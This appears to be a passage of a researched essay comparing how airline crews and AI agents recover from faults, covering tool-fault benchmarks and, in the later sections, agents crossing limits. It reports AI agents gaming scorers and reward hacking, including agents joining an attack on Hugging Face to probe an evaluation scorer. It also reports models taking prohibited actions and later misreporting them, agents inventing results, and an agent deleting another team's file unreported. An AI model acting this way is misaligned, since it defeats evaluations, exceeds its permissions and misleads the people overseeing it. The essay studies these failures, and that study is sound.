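The published procedure is evidently a poor description of how crews fly. But the other 87.6% of flights were not all rescues. The analysis could not distinguish between crews avoiding a storm, following a controller's instruction or drifting off the profile by mistake. Sarter and colleagues cite a later study of deviations from these procedures reported to a national safety database, in which more than 40% were intentional. Pilots in that study estimated that adjustments were necessary on roughly half of such arrivals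 at Charlotte, North Carolina.

### Where the figure of 157,000 comes from

NASA's best-known claim about pilots starts from the observation that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. NASA attributes the 20% figure to PARC/CAST (2013), the report of a joint working group that advised the FAA on flight-deck automation. The data came from safety audits in which trained observers watch crews at work.

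Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, combined this figure with accident statistics in what the slides call a thought experiment. The calculation has three steps:

- From 2007 to 2016, jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents, or one accident for about every 629,000 flights.
- If crews handle a malfunction on 20% of flights, they do so about 629,000 × 0.2 = 125,800 times for every accident.
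- Human error contributes to only 80% of accidents, so the number of interventions for each *error-related* accident is larger: 125,800 ÷ 0.8, or about 157,000.

In total, that is 48.8 million interventions against 310 error-related accidents.

The claim has since been widely repeated. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), which a NASA team wrote for the pilots' union, told airline pilots that they had "intervened to keep flights safe" this many times. The union is campaigning against plans to fly with fewer pilots. Butler, in *Embry-Riddle President Puts Forward New Approach to Resilient Performance in Aviation Safety*, repeats the 157,000 but gives the number of flights as 266 million, which would make the figure about 171,000. Holbrook's *Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (2024) says that analysis of crew performance suggests the figure,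 and no longer uses the words "thought experiment".

### What the figure leaves out

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio compares every malfunction that a crew dealt with, however minor, with only those pilot errors that contributed to an accident. It leaves out the errors that pilots or their colleagues caught in time. A fair comparison would be between interventions and all errors, or between accidents prevented and accidents caused.

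Most of the 48.8 million interventions were probably not rescues. Aircraft have backup systems, and manufacturers write checklists for the malfunctions they expect. A crew that works through the checklist for a failed generator is responding as trained to a problem the manufacturer foresaw, and the flight might well have landed safely even if the crew had done nothing. Holbrook and colleagues say that recovery is seamless in most cases.

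The estimate also assumes one intervention on each affected flight and applies a rate from audited flights to every jet in the world. It is too low in one respect, because it counts only malfunctions, while crews also deal with storms, traffic and controllers' mistakes.

The biggest gap is that the share of interventions that prevented an accident is unknown, because nobody can observe the same flight without its crew. NASA's figures are compatible with very different shares, such as the two invented ones used here. If one intervention in 1,000 prevented an accident, crews prevented about 48,800 accidents in those ten years, or 157 for each accident that their errors contributed to. If the share was one in a million, they prevented about 49, and their errors contributed to six times as many.

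The 157,000 figure is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 interventions prevented an accident, crews prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to. The break-even rate is about 31 prevented accidents a year across the world's jets. Crews would easily exceed it if the alternative were an empty cockpit, since today's airliners need pilots to complete a flight. But companies that want fewer pilots would replace them with machines that also handle malfunctions. Compared with such a machine, pilots would get credit only for the accidents it would have failed to prevent, and the machine would also make errors.

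Simulator trials come closest to showing how the same flight would go with fewer people. The Flight Safety Foundation describes trials in which two-pilot crews, crews with one pilot resting, and single pilots faced problems such as a fuel leak and unreliable airspeed readings. The two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately and kept better to the flight path. Sarter and colleagues report that in one test with unreliable airspeed, 67% of two-pilot crews noticed a warning light before more conspicuous alarms went off, compared with 56% of crews with one pilot resting and 33% of single pilots. A second pilot evidently helps with trained routines, but these trials do not show how a flight with no pilot would compare.

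### When the checklist was not enough

Sarter and colleagues picked 14 accidents between 1988 and 2018 that had ended better than anyone might have expected, and looked at what the crews had done. They used a framework from Rasmussen, a safety researcher whose work Leveson also draws on. It separates performance into three levels, which are roughly trained routine, adapting a known procedure, and working out a new solution.

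On Southwest Airlines flight 1380 in 2018, an engine broke apart and a fragment damaged a cabin window, killing one passenger. The checklist for landing on one engine called for wing flaps at 15 degrees. The captain chose 5 degrees because she was worried about controlling the damaged aircraft. The handbook gave no speed for a single-engine landing at that setting, so she added 20 knots to the speed for 15 degrees. This was an adapted procedure, in that the crew knew what kind of problem they had but recognised that the standard answer did not quite fit.

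The crew of United Airlines flight 232 had no procedure to follow when an engine failure on their DC-10 in 1989 disabled all three hydraulic systems, which moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered such a failure so unlikely that nobody had written one. The crew found that they could steer roughly by changing the power of the two remaining engines, and they got the aircraft to the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. It crashed on landing, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. After other pilots had tried the manoeuvre in a simulator, investigators concluded that crews could not train for it.

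United 232 is a very clear case of improvised recovery. At least eight of the 14 crews did something that Sarter and colleagues class as a new solution, but the category is broad. It also includes sensible decisions that were hardly inventive, such as photographing a damaged engine and choosing a more distant airport to keep a weakened aircraft away from mountains.

The 14 cases cannot show how often crews succeed, because Sarter and colleagues chose them for their good outcomes and left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis. For comparison, they describe TransAsia Airways flight 235, which lost power in one engine shortly after takeoff in 2015. The crew misdiagnosed the problem and shut down the engine that was still working, and 43 of the 58 people on board died.

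In half of the 14 accidents, crews also had help from extra pilots who happened to be on board. Qantas flight 32 had five pilots in the cockpit when an engine exploded in 2010, and they still needed 50 minutes to work through the relevant procedures. In Woods's terms, these flights had spare capacity, although nobody had planned it for an emergency. The captain of United 232 listed luck as the first factor in the outcome.

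### Everyday adjustment

People adapt procedures much more often than these accidents might suggest. Sarter and colleagues cite observations and interviews by American Airlines' safety department, which found that weather, air traffic control or technical problems require crews to adapt standard rules or procedures on 42% of flights. This is about twice NASA's 20%, partly because the airline's figure covers more than malfunctions.

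Surveys of normal flights gave similar results. In *The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations. Part II*, Billman, Hobbs and colleagues surveyed two groups of airline pilots, of 25 and 65, about flights they had made. Part of the work concerned crew briefings, in which pilots discuss what may happen and how they will handle it. Relatively few flights had gone exactly as planned, and pilots routinely anticipated changes and adapted to them. A change of plan is not a rescue, but an early change may make a rescue unnecessary, which makes the value of anticipation especially hard to measure.

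NASA has tried to find out what pilots are thinking as they fly. In the simulator study that Holbrook presented in 2024, twelve crews of Boeing 737 pilots flew arrivals into Charlotte with typical difficulties. In one scenario, storms were developing along the route and a passenger had barricaded himself in the lavatory. The next day, researchers played the crew a video of the flight, pausing it every minute to ask what they had been thinking.

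Holbrook gives coded results for a single crew, as an illustration. Of their 100 statements, 33 described thinking that an observer could not easily have seen, and 20 described useful actions that formal training did not directly cover. One first officer rested an arm on the thrust levers to feel whether the automation was changing the engine power. A captain took over the briefing in unusual situations so the other pilot could concentrate on flying, and called this "a technique I use a lot".

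Pilots pick up many habits from experience and from each other that fall between formal training and improvisation. Both actions could be habits of this kind, since neither comes straight from a manual and a technique that somebody uses often isn't improvised. Like the hospital secretary's personal checklist, these habits don't appear in the official job description, but in principle an observer could record them and a designer could build some of them into a design.

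Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and NASA are trying to do this at a larger scale. Butler, the university's president, says researchers are using speech recognition and language processing on recordings of simulator sessions, including the crews' own commentary afterwards. They are looking for moments when crews anticipate a problem, plan for it or coordinate a response. They are also developing a language model to search accident reports for similar behaviour. Butler gives no results yet. If the method works, researchers could use it to estimate how common each kind of adjustment is, but they would still need a way to judge what would have happened without it.

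### Surprises in software

Improvisation may make up a larger share of recovery in incident response, where engineers constantly change the system they maintain. In March 2017, engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX met researchers from Ohio State University in New York to compare outages that had surprised them. The resulting *STELLA* report, which Woods edited, examines three cases. In each, a minor event triggered an unnoticed weakness in the system, much as iLert's overly broad network rule later cut off its status pages. The report calls such weaknesses *dark debt*.

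No single engineer had an accurate picture of the whole system. Before they could repair it, they had to work out what was happening from indirect evidence and from what each of them knew about a different part. This is much closer to United 232 than to a failed generator. But the participants had picked these outages because they were surprising. The three cases are good evidence that engineers improvise recoveries, but don't show how many outages end with someone just restarting a server.

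### Mostly routine

Nobody has measured, in aviation or in software, how many recoveries come from trained routine and how many from improvisation. The evidence from aviation suggests that trained responses to known faults and adaptations of standard procedures are both very common, while new solutions to unforeseen problems appear to be rare.

The break-even figure of 31 accidents a year supports this. Six of the 14 accidents that Sarter and colleagues studied happened in the decade Holbrook used, and in at least three of those six the crew worked out something new. The list is incomplete, and some improvised recoveries surely went unrecorded. But if crews prevent more accidents than their errors contribute to, most of the difference probably comes from trained responses and adapted procedures. This does not establish the Safety-II claim that human adjustment is the main source of recovery.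 Crews adjust on a large share of flights, but the studies do not separate the effects of those adjustments from the effects of backup systems and well-written checklists.

It also means that machines might take over much of the work without being able to improvise. Sarter and colleagues think that well-practised skills such as manual flying are good candidates for automation, and that people and machines could share the work of applying known rules. They expect pilots to keep handling new problems for the foreseeable future, because AI lacks common sense and fails in situations even slightly different from its training. Their evidence includes an image-recognition program that mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had stuck a label on it. That was reasonable evidence about the systems of the time, but it is of little use for judging today's agents.

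Adapting procedures may be the harder test for automation, because it is common and requires the machine to detect that a familiar instruction has become wrong. On Qantas flight 32, fuel was leaking from the left wing, and the aircraft's computer displayed a procedure to correct the imbalance by transferring fuel from the right wing to the left. The crew understood why the wings were out of balance and did not follow the procedure. A system that could only carry out the procedure would have sent more fuel into the leaking wing.

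## How well agents recover when conditions change

The number of accidents that pilots prevent remains a guess, because nobody can repeat a flight without its crew. But researchers can give an AI agent the same task twice, first with everything working and then with a fault they have added, and compare the results. Several teams did this in 2026. In most of their experiments, they gave a language model a task and a set of *tools* (programs it can call to look something up or take an action) and made one of the tools malfunction.

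### Four kinds of fault

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a test built from 270 simulated tools for jobs such as checking the weather or booking a flight. Each of its 400 tasks takes between 5 and 15 tool calls, and later calls often need the results of earlier ones. The researchers ran every task without faults and with each of four kinds of fault. Each fault was either *visible*, meaning the tool returned an error message, or *hidden*, meaning it returned wrong content in the right format. Each was also either *temporary*, disappearing when the agent called the tool again, or *permanent*.

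In ToolMaze, an agent should call the tool again if a fault is temporary. If the fault is permanent, it should find other tools that do the same job. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative, and in those the agent succeeds if it stops and reports the problem.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71% and GPT-5.5 70%. The table gives the success rates of two of these models under each fault. There were two sets of instructions: the ordinary set, which did not mention faults, and a set that warned the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data and explained what to do about it.

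| Fault | Claude, ordinary | Claude, warned | Gemini, ordinary | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | 49% | 76% | 60% | 65% |
| Visible, permanent | 27% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Hidden, temporary | 6% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| Hidden, permanent | 6% | 25% | 9% | 34% |

The very poor results under ordinary instructions are partly due to the instructions themselves, which required the agent to complete every part of the task and included no guidance on stopping. In the tasks with no alternative tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 9% of the visible permanent faults correctly under these instructions, and 60% under instructions that specified when to stop.

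The warned agents' trouble with hidden faults is harder to excuse. On average across the nine models, they recovered from 81% of the visible temporary faults they met but only about 28% of the hidden temporary ones. Calling the tool again would have fixed either kind, so most of the difference probably comes from agents not noticing the hidden faults.

Other tests with visible and hidden faults also found large drops. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing tests of customer service and other tool use. It compared seven open models, which anyone can download, on ten sets of tasks. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The test was harsh, since up to 40% of tool calls could go wrong. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials without faults. When the researchers added faults to those successful trials,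 the agents recovered in 46.7% of them.

Larger models do not necessarily close this gap. Among the six open models in ToolMaze, models ten times larger scored about 18 points higher on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points higher on recovery, although six models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend. The warning alone raised Claude's average success under faults by 20 points.

### Why a hidden fault is a different test

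An error message gives an agent a sign that something is wrong, which is Leveson's first condition for a rescue. When a tool returns a plausible wrong answer instead, the agent has to detect the error itself by comparing the answer with what it expected or with another source. MCAS received plausible but wrong readings from its faulty sensor and acted on them. In a similar case, the computer on Qantas flight 32 displayed the wrong fuel procedure, but the crew noticed the error.

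ToolMaze's hidden faults are relatively easy to detect, because Zhu and colleagues told the language model that generated them to make the errors obvious to any human or AI reader. Examples in the guidelines included negative prices, the weather in Tokyo when the user had asked about Beijing, a list of two items with a stated total of ten, and a confirmed booking with no booking number. In one task, a tool returned a corrupted cryptocurrency price. One agent checked the price, recognised that it could not be right and asked again, while another used it to calculate the value of a portfolio. In a task where the corruption was permanent, an agent recognised it but went on to the next step anyway.

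In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents with both visible and hidden tool errors. A hidden error might be a number that was 20 to 60% too high or too low, or a list with one item missing. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked through 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. They reported a problem in 91.3% of cases with a visible error, 58.8% of cases with a hidden one, and 26.8% of comparable cases with no injected error, although some of those last reports were about real errors in the simulated environments. Hidden errors therefore raised the reporting rate by only 32 percentage points.

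Half of these models were reasoning models. They noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally well. This doesn't fit well with Yildiz's argument that reasoning models are most useful when an incident is new. However, the models were fairly small or old, and Kraishan let them think only briefly.

Nobody could catch some of these errors. If a tool reports a share price 20% too low, and the agent has no second source or earlier price to compare it with, a careful person would accept the figure too. A low detection rate therefore includes both errors the agent missed through carelessness and errors it had no way to detect. To separate them, researchers would need people to do the same tasks with the same information.

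### Knowing what has gone wrong

The clearest evidence on what separates recovery from failure comes from Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*. Their test, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, each with one of five problems:

- *Changed interface*: the tool no longer works as its documentation describes, for example because someone has renamed a field.
- *Garbled request*: the agent calls the right tool, but part of the request gets lost or altered on the way.
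- *Service failure*: the tool times out or crashes.
- *Unfamiliar output*: the right answer comes back in an unexpected form, such as with a unit attached.
- *Conflicting evidence*: sources disagree, or some of them are incomplete.

Every task still has at least one route to the correct answer, but the best of the twelve models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3% of them. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%. Agents coped best with unfamiliar output and worst with garbled requests. GPT-5.4, for instance, solved 73% of the tasks with unfamiliar output and 28% of those with garbled requests.

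Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks to see what the agents lacked, and found that they could usually deal with a problem once they were told what it was. The models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher with working tools than with faulty ones. The researchers then gave agents that had failed either ten more rounds, which raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, or a brief explanation of what was wrong with the tools, which raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini reached 52% with the extra rounds and 84% with the explanation.

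When left on their own after a first failed call, the models called the same tool again between 44% and 76% of the time. In nearly half of the failed runs, the agent kept calling tools without getting any closer to an answer. Woods would call this holding to an outdated approach. It also weakens the argument that agents are valuable in a crisis because they don't get tired, since an agent that has misunderstood the problem may keep repeating the same mistake.

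This result is compatible with iLert's and Google's reports that incident-response agents are good at diagnosis. Those agents start from an alert or a complaint, and their only task is to find the fault. The agents in ToolBench-X were doing another task and had to work out along the way that they could not rely on a tool. A company could therefore have some agents that investigate outages well and others that fail to notice an outage affecting their own work.

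### Same error, different place

Even a visible error can have different effects depending on how it reaches the agent. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied this in 13 open models of modest size, using three kinds of error that call for different actions. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, fill in the field after an empty-field error, and stop and tell the user after being denied permission.

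In the first study, the researchers initially left the error in the tool's reply, where it would normally appear. After a temporary error, five of the six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The researchers then removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error as a note in the user's turn. With this change, the same five models responded correctly to recoverable errors almost every time.

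The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, had always repeated its calls properly, but under the new arrangement it no longer stopped when it lacked permission. Adding the sentence "Do not call any tool again" made no difference in any of 60 cases, but when a new message was placed after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. In a second study with larger models, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases under the normal arrangement, in 2% when the researchers removed the failed call, and in 100% when they kept it and added a new message after it.

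A person who understands that they lack permission will stop regardless of where in the conversation they read this. These models seem to have been responding partly to the layout of the text, which is closer to Hollnagel's unexplained variability than to adjustment. Engineers can change the layout easily. Woo and colleagues wrote software that detects common errors and adds such a message. The software raised success on ToolMaze's visible faults by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion, but it had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks.

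Another test of the added message used a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service and write the results to a file. When the service refused access, agents without the message sometimes invented the results, which passes a hidden error on to whoever uses the file next. The smaller of two Qwen models did this in 33% of runs and the larger in 50%. With the message, both reported the problem every time. Each model had only six tasks, so the percentages are rough. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that asking an agent to reflect on its work does not by itself make recovery reliable, and proposes a separate monitor that bases its decisions on what the tools returned.

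Advice can also make agents do worse. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) had agents read files, create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a system programmers use to manage code. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a list of unfinished steps with advice or a neutral message offering another turn. The older model GPT-4o mini succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the neutral message and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 cases where only the neutral version succeeded, GitLab's simulated reply had told the agent to wait one or five seconds, and the advised agent gave up. This may be because the advice ended with an instruction to report the work as incomplete if a step remained blocked. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol also did worse with advice in 17 of 215 comparisons and better in none.

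Kraishan also added a line asking agents to check each result, but it did not improve detection. General encouragement to be careful seems to do little, and a badly fitting instruction does harm. Specific information about the fault does help. In the ToolMaze trials by Woo and colleagues, software given the exact type of fault did 17 to 19 points better than software that had to infer it from the error's wording. In a live system, if the agent can't work out the type of fault, a person usually has to supply it.

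Repeating a call can be dangerous. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second request could pay the bill twice. Engineers can avoid this with *idempotency*, a design in which repeating a request has no further effect. In *UndoBench*, a method based on idempotency recovered in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for simply retrying. Leveson would recognise this as good engineering, because it removes the hazard instead of relying on the agent to remember it.

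### When the rules change

A tool failure is a fairly narrow disturbance, since the task and the rest of the world stay the same. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested broader disturbances with a game in which the player moves around a grid, collects three pieces of a key and leaves through a door. The player sees only the nearby squares, sometimes incorrectly. Every 25 steps, conditions change, which can make moves less reliable or use more energy. Every 50 steps, the game can move the player to another square, and hazards spread in the meantime. Some tiles follow a rule that the player can discover only by trying them.

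Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of its games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 48%, and GPT-5 mini 34%. On the largest, these four models won between 26% and 38%. Qwen3, an open model, won one of its 150 games. The rankings changed with grid size, which is unsurprising because a result near 50% over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 points.

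The models' strategies differed more clearly than their scores. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early turns looking around, and on the smallest grid it averaged 23 steps in the games it won, compared with 35 for GPT-5.2. Qwen3 looked around very little before trying out tiles, which took up its early turns and much of its energy.

The main results include no games without changing conditions, so it is hard to tell how much the changes hurt the agents' performance. The researchers also varied one disturbance at a time, but they ran only five games per setting, and some of the results were odd. For example, GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because the moves helped it explore.

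Luck also matters. In the standard set-up, two of the three pieces of the key are visible from the start. The player can get the third from a hidden square or from either of two rule tiles, each of which gives a piece at most half the time. Using only the tiles, even a perfect player would fail in at least a quarter of games. Players tended to do better when there were more hidden squares. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute this to more systematic exploration, but hidden squares can also contain pieces of the key.

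The game is still closer to a surprise than a tool timeout is, because the player has to learn an unexplained rule. But the instructions warned the agents that the world might change. The agents also saw only their surroundings and a short record of recent events at each turn, whereas a person would probably draw a map. An agent that can keep notes, as iLert's does, might do better here as well.

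### What the odds add up to

Moderate differences in recovery become large over a long job. Suppose a job has *n* steps, a disturbance hits each step with probability *d*, and the agent recovers from a disturbance with probability *r*. A step then goes wrong for good with probability *d*(1 − *r*), and the chance that the whole job succeeds is

(1 − *d*(1 − *r*))^*n*

If conditions change at 10% of steps (*d* = 0.1) in a 20-step job (*n* = 20), an agent that recovers 90% of the time finishes about 82% of its jobs, and one that recovers half the time finishes about 36%. These figures match the earlier calculation about an agent's own mistakes because the same share of steps, 1% or 5%, is left uncorrected. Over 100 steps, even the agent that recovers 90% of the time finishes only about 37% of its jobs.

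ToolMaze's average recovery rates give a rough idea of how much hidden faults could reduce the share of jobs an agent finishes. If all disturbances were temporary, an agent would finish about 69% of 20-step jobs when they were visible (*r* = 81%) and about 22% when they were hidden (*r* = 28%).

The formula assumes that disturbances are independent of each other and that each recovery is independent of earlier ones, but neither is true in practice. A server that has failed usually stays down for a while, so one outage can affect ten steps in a row and disable the backup as well. An agent that misses a certain kind of fault once will probably miss it the next time too.

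In an extreme case, an agent might always recover from half of all kinds of fault and never from the other half, with each job exposed to only one kind. Its average recovery rate is still 50%. It finishes all the jobs exposed to faults it can handle, but only the 12% of the other jobs that have no disturbance, so it finishes 56% overall. That is better than 36%, but rerunning a failed job with the same agent would rarely help.

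The formula also fails for hidden faults because their effects carry into later steps. If an agent accepts a wrong price at step 3, it uses that price in its calculations at steps 4 to 10. If it notices the mistake at step 10, it has to redo the work and may already have acted on the wrong figure.

Measuring *r* is also hard, since an agent may recover in one run and fail in the next. When Kraishan ran each model twice on the same task without any fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Some of the different endings may have been equally acceptable, but a disturbed run can still end differently from an undisturbed one even if the disturbance had no effect. Removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, but the effects of timeouts, renamed fields and hidden errors were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The scoring may partly explain the result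 for hidden errors, since Kraishan changed only what the agent saw and left the underlying records correct.

### Faults that somebody chose

Most of these results come from models that their makers have since replaced, and many come from open models that were never among the strongest. The main exception is Gupta's later experiments, in which GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable task for which there is a result, even without advice. Recovery was easy in these tasks, because the instructions contained the exact text that the agents had to write, and the software around them retried some failed requests automatically. Still, the results suggest that ordinary server errors are no longer much of an obstacle for the newest agents. It is less clear whether these agents have improved as much at noticing hidden faults, because the large drops on those faults come from older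 models.

An agent recovering from a server error is comparable to a crew following a checklist after a generator fails, because in both cases somebody foresaw the fault. The test designers chose faults from a list of things that commonly go wrong, and they usually made sure that the agent could still succeed. Chen and colleagues included impossible tasks in training, where the agent should give up and hand the problem to someone else, but left them out of the evaluation because existing tests give no credit for stopping correctly.

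A fault that the tester foresaw can still surprise the agent. An agent that hasn't been warned about faults has a wrong picture of its situation when it asks for the weather in Beijing and gets Tokyo's, which is what Woods means by a surprise. The hidden faults under ordinary instructions are therefore the most informative part of ToolMaze, and the 6 to 9% figures in the table are its most worrying results, even if the instructions explain some of the failures.

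However, these tests leave almost no room for improvised recovery. Zhu and colleagues listed every valid route through each ToolMaze task in advance, so that they could measure how far an agent strayed from the shortest one, and the simulated world contains no other routes. The crew of United 232 steered with the engines, a method no one had listed in advance. An agent in ToolMaze can't do anything comparable. The tests may therefore underestimate agents' ability to improvise, while overestimating them in another respect.

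Comparisons with people would help to interpret the scores. Tian and colleagues had five reviewers, all with doctorates or studying for one, check that the tasks in ToolBench-X were clear and solvable. This check is useful, but it doesn't show how well people would do with the same faulty tools if they didn't know what was wrong with them. A score of 51% would look much worse if people scored 95% than if they also fell for the garbled requests.

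Some researchers have tested agents under more realistic conditions. Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 points in six real sessions of a coding agent. One of the larger models chose the right next action in about 23% of cases when the error arrived in the usual way, and 58% when they added their message. They also describe MCP-Atlas, a test in which agents use live services and face whatever limits and mismatches occur. Nobody chooses these faults in advance, though most are probably of familiar kinds. Google's nightly tests use real incidents that engineers have already solved.

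A more demanding experiment would recreate an outage that had puzzled the engineers who handled it, but change it so that the usual repair does harm. Agents and engineers who had never seen the outage would then work on it with the same logs and permissions. Each agent would need several runs because runs differ so much. The scoring should credit any repair that works, including one the designers had not thought of, and should also credit stopping when no safe repair exists.

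## Whether agents' improvising serves the purpose and fits with others' work

If any repair that works counts as a success in an experiment, the designers have to define "works". Resilience engineers would not say that an agent had recovered from the iLert outage if it got the figures updating by reopening the security hole. Holbrook and colleagues attribute success in aviation to "sensible adjustments", which excludes many possible adjustments. An improvised repair therefore has to serve the purpose of the work without damaging what other people or agents are doing.

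### Obstacles and limits

An agent constantly runs into obstacles, such as a refused request, a locked file or a failing test. Some are accidents that it's the agent's job to get around, and others are limits that somebody set for a reason. The error message may look the same in both cases. iLert's network rule was partly a mistake and partly a deliberate limit, because it blocked too much but also kept attackers out.

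Knowing what a rule is for helps people judge whether a workaround still provides the protection the rule was meant to give. When a colleague read the medication record aloud at the door of the isolation room, the patient still had the protection of the bedside check. Marking a late medicine as "delayed" to clear the warning removes the warning's protection without replacing it.

Persistence makes the problem worse even if the agent's judgement stays the same. If each new attempt at a blocked task has a 2% chance of crossing a limit that mattered, an agent that gives up after five attempts has about a 10% chance of crossing at least one such limit, and an agent that makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance. The real risk probably grows faster, because an agent that has tried all the legitimate routes has only illegitimate ones left.

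Training can add to the risk. Developers often reward a model when its work passes an automatic check, so a shortcut that passes without doing the task properly gets the same reward as honest work. Researchers call taking such shortcuts *reward hacking*.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on another company's platform, Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Investigators in an inquiry with the evaluation organisation METR called the main model "highly-persistent internal model" (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were ingenious, but they used their ingenuity against the purpose of the evaluation, which was to measure what they could do within the rules.

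Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, placing 43.4% under overeagerness, 17.2% under destructive actions and 6% under reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the jobs that went well, so they can't show how common these problems are. But they suggest that users complain more often about agents that did more than they were asked to than about agents that gamed a test.

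### How widely cheating rates differ

The best evidence that agents can be persistent enough to be useful without cheating comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. If they couldn't, companies would have to choose between agents that adapt and agents they can trust. The tracker includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary.

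OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, nearly 80 times as often. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, the older Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences mean little, but sampling error cannot explain a range this large.

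All these models are language models that work through tasks in broadly the same way, so the differences must come largely from how their makers trained and configured them. A model could also have a low cheating rate because it gave up early, since the rate doesn't measure how much of the work it finished. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the lowest rates belong to recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, which companies use for long and difficult jobs.

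Instructions also affect how much agents cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that the average cheating rate of 22 models on a cybersecurity test fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after being told not to.

Cheating therefore looks like a tendency that developers can strengthen or weaken but have not yet eliminated. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an organisation that gave agents 100 jobs with the same temptations as the tests would have about a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating. Faisal also notes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, so developers can't safely treat cheating on tests as harmless.

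Banning agents from breaking rules would be too crude a remedy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. That definition is reasonable for an evaluation, because the rules make the result meaningful, but on a hospital ward it would count what the nurse did with the trolley as cheating.

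### What the law allows a pilot

Aviation has a more precise way to permit rule-breaking. Section 91.3 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules, but only as far as needed to meet the emergency. The FAA can then require a written report. Section 121.557 gives airline captains similar authority, but they must keep air traffic control and the airline's dispatchers informed while they use it and send a report afterwards.

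This gives pilots a lot of freedom, but only for a specific purpose. A captain may legally land without clearance because the cabin is on fire, but not to avoid arriving late.

Some AI models seem to make exceptions to rules even when there is no emergency. In AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable. Both models had only an unsolved exercise at stake. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports attempted cheating in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI considers such figures a lower bound because the language model that looks for cheating may miss some of it.

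The models also did badly at accounting for their choices. Axios reports that when AISI questioned them afterwards, they often failed to admit that they had cheated, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. A pilot who knows he will have to report a decision has a reason to think about its justification beforehand. The report also lets others judge the decision and perhaps change a rule that did not fit.

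An agent has no licence to lose, so the first effect may be weak or absent. The second effect doesn't depend on the agent having anything at stake. A company could let an agent exceed its usual permissions in a declared emergency, provided the agent states its reason, an engineer gets an immediate alert, and separate software records what the agent does. The record must be separate because the models so often failed to admit what they had done. This would be looser than the fixed list of actions that Google allows its agent, but people could still stop a bad decision or learn from a good one.

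### Why one responder may not be enough

One of Gray Swan's examples also involves the second condition, fitting in with others' work. An agent was assigned to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, according to Faisal. Someone who checked only the free space would have considered the job a success.

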